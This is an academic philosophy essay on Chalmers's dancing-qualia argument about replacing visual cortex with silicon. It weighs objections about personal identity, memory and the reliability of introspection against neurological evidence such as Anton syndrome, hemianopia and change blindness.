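A subject can fail to notice a difference between two experiences only if that subject has had both. Van Heuveln and colleagues argue that Chalmers never shows this. They call the person with the switch Bob, and they call the system made up of his brain and body CarboBob when his own visual cortex is connected and SiliBob when the silicon copy is connected. CarboBob sees a red apple and SiliBob sees a blue one. Experience therefore changes when the switch flips, but it doesn't follow that anyone experiences the change, because CarboBob and SiliBob may be different subjects.

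They think Chalmers's wording hides this step. When he writes that red and blue dance before an "inner eye", he suggests that a viewer in the rest of the brain watches whatever the visual cortex sends. But the rest of the brain can't see without a visual cortex, so there is no such viewer.

They ask whether the newly connected system experiences any change, and they answer that it doesn't. They don't claim that Bob really is two people, since they think it would beg the question to count individuals either by physical make-up or by functional organisation.

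To support it, they imagine a more drastic switch. Each flip instantly copies Bob's whole brain into the other material and destroys the old one. The new silicon brain would be the same even if no neural brain had come before it, so they see no way for it to detect that the old brain saw red. SiliBob also doesn't exclaim that he has just become conscious. They argue that the same is true of the original switch. SiliBob is physically just as he would be if he had always had a silicon cortex. In that case he would have noticed no change, so he notices none now.

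This last argument seems sound, but it supports Chalmers's own claim that the subject would notice nothing. Van Heuveln and colleagues also agree with him that it would be very implausible for Bob to report no change if the colours were dancing before his eyes. They therefore disagree with him about whether the change happens to one person.

Chalmers limits the switch to 20 to 25 per cent of the brain to avoid creating a new person. Exchanging the whole brain goes well beyond this limit, so what we say about that case needn't apply to Bob.

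Ordinary cases suggest that a smaller replacement leaves the same person in place, though Chalmers doesn't argue for this in detail. Someone who loses a large area of their brain to a stroke is still the same person. If losing a piece of visual cortex doesn't create a new person, it is hard to see why replacing it with silicon would.

A type-physicalist has a further reason to accept that there is one subject. Suppose Bob is listening to a long note on a cello when the switch flips. The neurons that process the sound are undisturbed, and if hearing the note is identical to their activity, the experience of the note continues. Someone hears the note begin while having a red experience of an apple and hears it end while having a blue one. A type-physicalist who says there are two subjects must therefore accept that a new listener takes over partway through the note, although nothing has happened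 to the neurons responsible for hearing it.

A holist could resist this, but holists already deny that silicon in a small area changes the experience.

### What the subject remembers

Even if Bob is one person, he may be unable to compare the two colours. Van Heuveln and colleagues describe two ways in which someone might remember a colour. In one, the brain stores past experiences and retrieves them unchanged, so SiliBob could compare the red experience with the blue one and notice the difference. They reject this account because the brain stores a physical record, and an experience occurs only when the brain uses that record.

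On the view they prefer, remembering a colour reactivates some of the mechanisms that produced the original experience. Those mechanisms are in the visual cortex, and Bob is now using a silicon version of it. When SiliBob remembers how the apple looked a moment ago, he therefore remembers it as blue. Since it also looks blue now, he has no reason to suspect a switch. When the neurons are reconnected, CarboBob sees and remembers red.

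Appealing to changed memories is probably the best way to make Bob's failure to notice the switch seem normal. If someone's colour experiences and all their colour memories changed together overnight, we wouldn't expect them to notice. The premise that a subject would notice the switch is plausible only if their memories are accurate. A type-physicalist can say that Bob's memories misrepresent how the apple looked, even though they play the same causal role as before.

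It does require that seeing a colour and remembering it depend on the same circuit. In *When visual metacognition fails* (2024), Michel, Gao and colleagues cite studies in which people could still form visual images after damage to the early visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. If perception needs a circuit that imagery can do without, Chalmers can have the surgeons replace only that circuit. After the flip, the subject sees the apple as blue, pictures a tomato in faint red, and judges that the two colours match. On Block's account, both colours would then be part of the single thought that they match.

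We can also remove memory from the case. Suppose the switch exchanges only the left half of the visual cortex, as in Zuboff's case, and the subject stares at the centre of a plain red sheet of paper. After the flip, the left side of the sheet still looks red and the right side looks blue. Both colours are there at once, with a border down the middle, yet the subject attends to the border and says the sheet is a single colour.

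Memory doesn't explain this mistake. It is also hard to divide the person into two subjects, because one person sees the whole sheet. Personal identity is no more of a problem than before, since the surgeons have replaced less of the brain. A type-physicalist who wants to keep premises 4 and 5 has to explain why the subject would fail to notice a difference between two present experiences.

### Whether introspection can be trusted after the flip

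Chalmers's claim that rational, attentive people generally judge their experiences correctly rests on familiar cases, all of which involve brains made of neurons. A generalisation can hold in every case so far and still depend on something those cases share. Pendulum clocks, for example, kept good time on land but not at sea, where the ship's motion disturbed the pendulum.

If Chalmers answers that nothing in the subject is malfunctioning, he faces Block's objection, reported by Mogensen, that organisation alone can't settle whether introspection works. The silicon responds correctly to the apple, so the subject's perception of the apple is working. But introspection is supposed to track the experience, and whether it still does so after the flip depends on whether the experience has changed. So we can't tell whether the subject's introspection is working until we know whether silicon can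 produce red experiences.

Schwitzgebel reaches a similar conclusion from his point about whom Chalmers needs to persuade. These people must doubt Robot, the complete silicon isomorph, when it says that it has vivid experiences of red. They should then also doubt a system that differs from Robot by one neuron, and it is unclear where along the series their doubt should stop. They trust the ordinary person at the other end, but Schwitzgebel sees no better reason to extend that trust toward Robot than to extend the distrust toward the person.

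He adds that proving introspection infallible wouldn't help Chalmers, because the doubter could reply that Robot isn't introspecting at all and only produces the words an introspecting person would. The same might then be true of the systems in between.

Whether to trust one of the subject's reports after the switch depends on which parts of the brain produce it, not on the overall share of silicon, which may be only 1 per cent. Someone who distrusts silicon has no reason to doubt the subject's report of a headache, because neurons produce the headache and carry the signal that leads to the report. The report about the colour of the apple depends on a signal from the silicon circuit, so it is the only report that a small replacement puts in doubt.

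Schwitzgebel uses a deliberately crude model to explain how the error would arise. In the model, introspection takes place in a single module, which sends the visual areas a query about whether there is any red experience. The silicon circuit does everything the neurons did, so it returns the same signal whether or not there is a red experience, and the result is a judgment that there is one. He compares this to looking at a red tree 50 feet away through a device that turns red light into green. Even someone with excellent eyesight would call the tree green, and we wouldn't find that strange.

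The model also explains how the subject could miss the border on the sheet of paper. The module queries the left and right sides, receives the same response from both, and classifies them as matching. Real introspection is surely more complicated, as Schwitzgebel says, but any mechanism that relies on signals from the visual areas could make the same error.

Someone might object that no signal is needed, because the person experiences whatever the module represents. Schwitzgebel replies that the surgeons would then have to replace the module itself. The new one would represent colours the same way and exchange the same signals with the rest of the brain, so the subject still couldn't report a difference. He compares this to seeing one shade of maroon, blinking, and seeing a slightly different shade without noticing. People lack the concepts and memory to track such small differences.

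The comparison with maroon is weak. He admits that the change in the switch case is much larger, but says the subject misses it for a similar reason, namely that the subject has no concept suited to it. Yet the subject has concepts of red and blue and can tell a red apple from a blue plum. The subject misses the switch because the silicon's blue experience has no way to activate the concept of blue, and nothing similar happens when someone forgets a shade of maroon.

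A type-physicalist can combine this explanation with an account of why people are normally right about their experiences. In every brain so far, the signal that makes people say they see red comes from the neural activity that is identical to seeing red, so the signal is reliable. On this account, the noticing premise holds for everyone alive but not for the person with the switch. Similarly, someone who has only handled real coins can reliably recognise money by its look and weight, but might not be able to detect a perfect counterfeit.

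This is a good defence against the charge of absurdity, but it gives no independent evidence that the experience changes. It also leaves the type-physicalist with an unusual error. In a line that Schwitzgebel quotes with approval, Block says that familiar cases "provide no precedent for such massive unreliability". One can read this as a warning against applying the ordinary generalisation to such a strange case, but it also means that critics of Chalmers can't simply cite ordinary mistakes about experience as precedents.

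### People who don't notice that they have lost their sight

The nearest cases come from neurology. In Anton syndrome, a person becomes completely blind, usually after a stroke, and doesn't realise it. Michel and colleagues describe a patient who said that a comb in front of him was a small exercise book. When someone suggested that the image might come from his memory, he insisted that he could see the book. Another patient, who couldn't say how many fingers a doctor was holding up, shouted that he could see well.

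Patients with Anton syndrome are blind but don't notice it. Chalmers sets them aside because their reasoning is impaired, and in that case, he says, "anything goes". Mogensen points out that Chalmers still has to explain why it is so much harder to accept that Joe could be blind without noticing than that these patients are.

Impaired reasoning plausibly explains some cases of Anton syndrome, though Michel and colleagues doubt that it explains them all. It is a less plausible explanation for milder and much more common conditions, such as hemianopia and age-related macular degeneration. Hemianopia is blindness in half of the visual field caused by brain damage, while macular degeneration damages the retina and causes a blind area at the centre. The table gives some of the figures that Michel and colleagues collected.

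| Condition | People studied | Share unaware of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hemianopia | tested within a week of a stroke | 19% |
| Hemianopia | tested within 24 hours, leaving out people with psychiatric disorders or dementia | 62% |
| Hemianopia | the study with the highest figure | 88% |
| Macular degeneration | 153 people, some with blind areas 30 degrees across | 56% |

The figures for hemianopia vary widely, perhaps partly because some studies tested people sooner than others. But even the study that left out people with dementia and psychiatric disorders found that most patients were unaware of losing half their visual field. Many patients accept that something is wrong once a doctor shows them a map of their visual field, as a rational person would. People with macular degeneration have a disease of the eye, so their blindness doesn't come from damage to the parts of the brain that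 form beliefs. Chalmers's reply, which appeals to impaired reasoning, doesn't fit these people well.

He could say instead that the patients aren't paying attention. Some stroke patients do ignore one side of space, a condition called neglect. But Michel and colleagues conclude that neglect probably doesn't explain most cases of unawareness. They report that people can be unaware of hemianopia without having neglect, and that patients often turn their head or eyes to make up for the missing side.

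Their own explanation is that people notice a loss of vision only if their brain predicts what normal vision would deliver, compares this with the input it gets, and registers a mismatch. If no error signal arrives, people assume that their vision is normal. This fits the switch closely, because the silicon circuit delivers exactly the input that the rest of the brain expects. There is no mismatch, so the subject notices nothing.

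Still, most of these patients fail to notice that something is missing, which is different from misdescribing something vivid in front of them. Someone with hemianopia doesn't mention the apple on the blind side, but the person with the switch describes its colour in detail. Macular degeneration develops slowly, whereas the switch is instant. The patients can also discover what they are missing when they bump into furniture or fail a test they expected to pass. The person with the switch passes every test, so nothing could reveal the mistake to them.

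A case of complete colour blindness after brain damage is closer. The patient said that all the coloured objects he was shown were greyish, but when doctors pointed out that he couldn't see colours, he was astonished and blamed the lighting. He still knew what colours things were. When asked whether it was hard to eat food without colour, he said no, because you just know what colour food is, and spinach is green. He seems to have described his current experiences correctly without noticing that they had changed. Block's account would predict the same pattern for the switch, except that the patient's descriptions changed from "green" to "greyish", while the subject with the switch goes on saying "red".

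### Changes that people miss while looking

People with healthy eyes and brains also miss large changes. In *Failure to detect changes to people during a real-world interaction* (1998), Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin had an experimenter stop pedestrians on a university campus and ask for directions. During the conversation, two people carrying a door walked between them, and a second experimenter replaced the first. Eight of the 15 pedestrians kept giving directions without noticing that they were talking to someone else.

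Ronald Rensink, Kevin O'Regan and James Clark studied the role of attention more directly in *To See or Not to See* (1997). They alternated two versions of a photograph, with a brief blank screen after each, and asked people to find the difference. People took about 5 seconds on average to find a change in something of central interest, and about 11 seconds for something less important. Without the blank screens, they needed only about a second.

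These results suggest that people notice a change mainly because it produces a sudden signal that attracts their attention, or because they are already attending to the thing that changes and compare it with what they remember. The door and the blank screens hide the signal, so people have to rely on attention and memory. Chalmers can point out that the noticing premise already requires attention. The pedestrians were attending to the conversation, and many may not have attended to the man's face or clothes. Someone who knows which part of a photograph is changing sees the change at once.

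The pedestrians were also right about what they saw after the door had passed, but they failed to compare the second man with the first. So change blindness supports the claim that people can judge correctly what they see at two moments and still miss the difference. It gives no example of someone who attends to a patch of colour, knows that it may change from red to blue, watches it do so repeatedly and sees nothing happen. In the switch case, the circuit's outputs don't change, so the sudden signal is missing, and paying attention doesn't help because the signals don't differ.

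The red sheet of paper is harder to match with a real case because the two colours are present together, but one case comes close. Michel and colleagues mention a patient, first described by the ophthalmologist Louis Verrey in the nineteenth century, who had lost colour vision only in the right half of the visual field and was unaware of it. Presumably half of a red sheet would have looked red to this patient and the other half grey. Similar patients later called objects "washed out" without realising that they had lost any colour vision, and people can fail to notice such a loss even when they do not neglect that side of space.

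Chalmers could say that the damage in these patients blocked information about the loss, whereas the person with the switch has all the normal connections. A type-physicalist could answer that intact connections don't help if the information they carry is wrong. Verrey's patient would have failed a colour test in the right half of the visual field and could have learned about the loss from the result, but the person looking at the red sheet would pass the same test in both halves.
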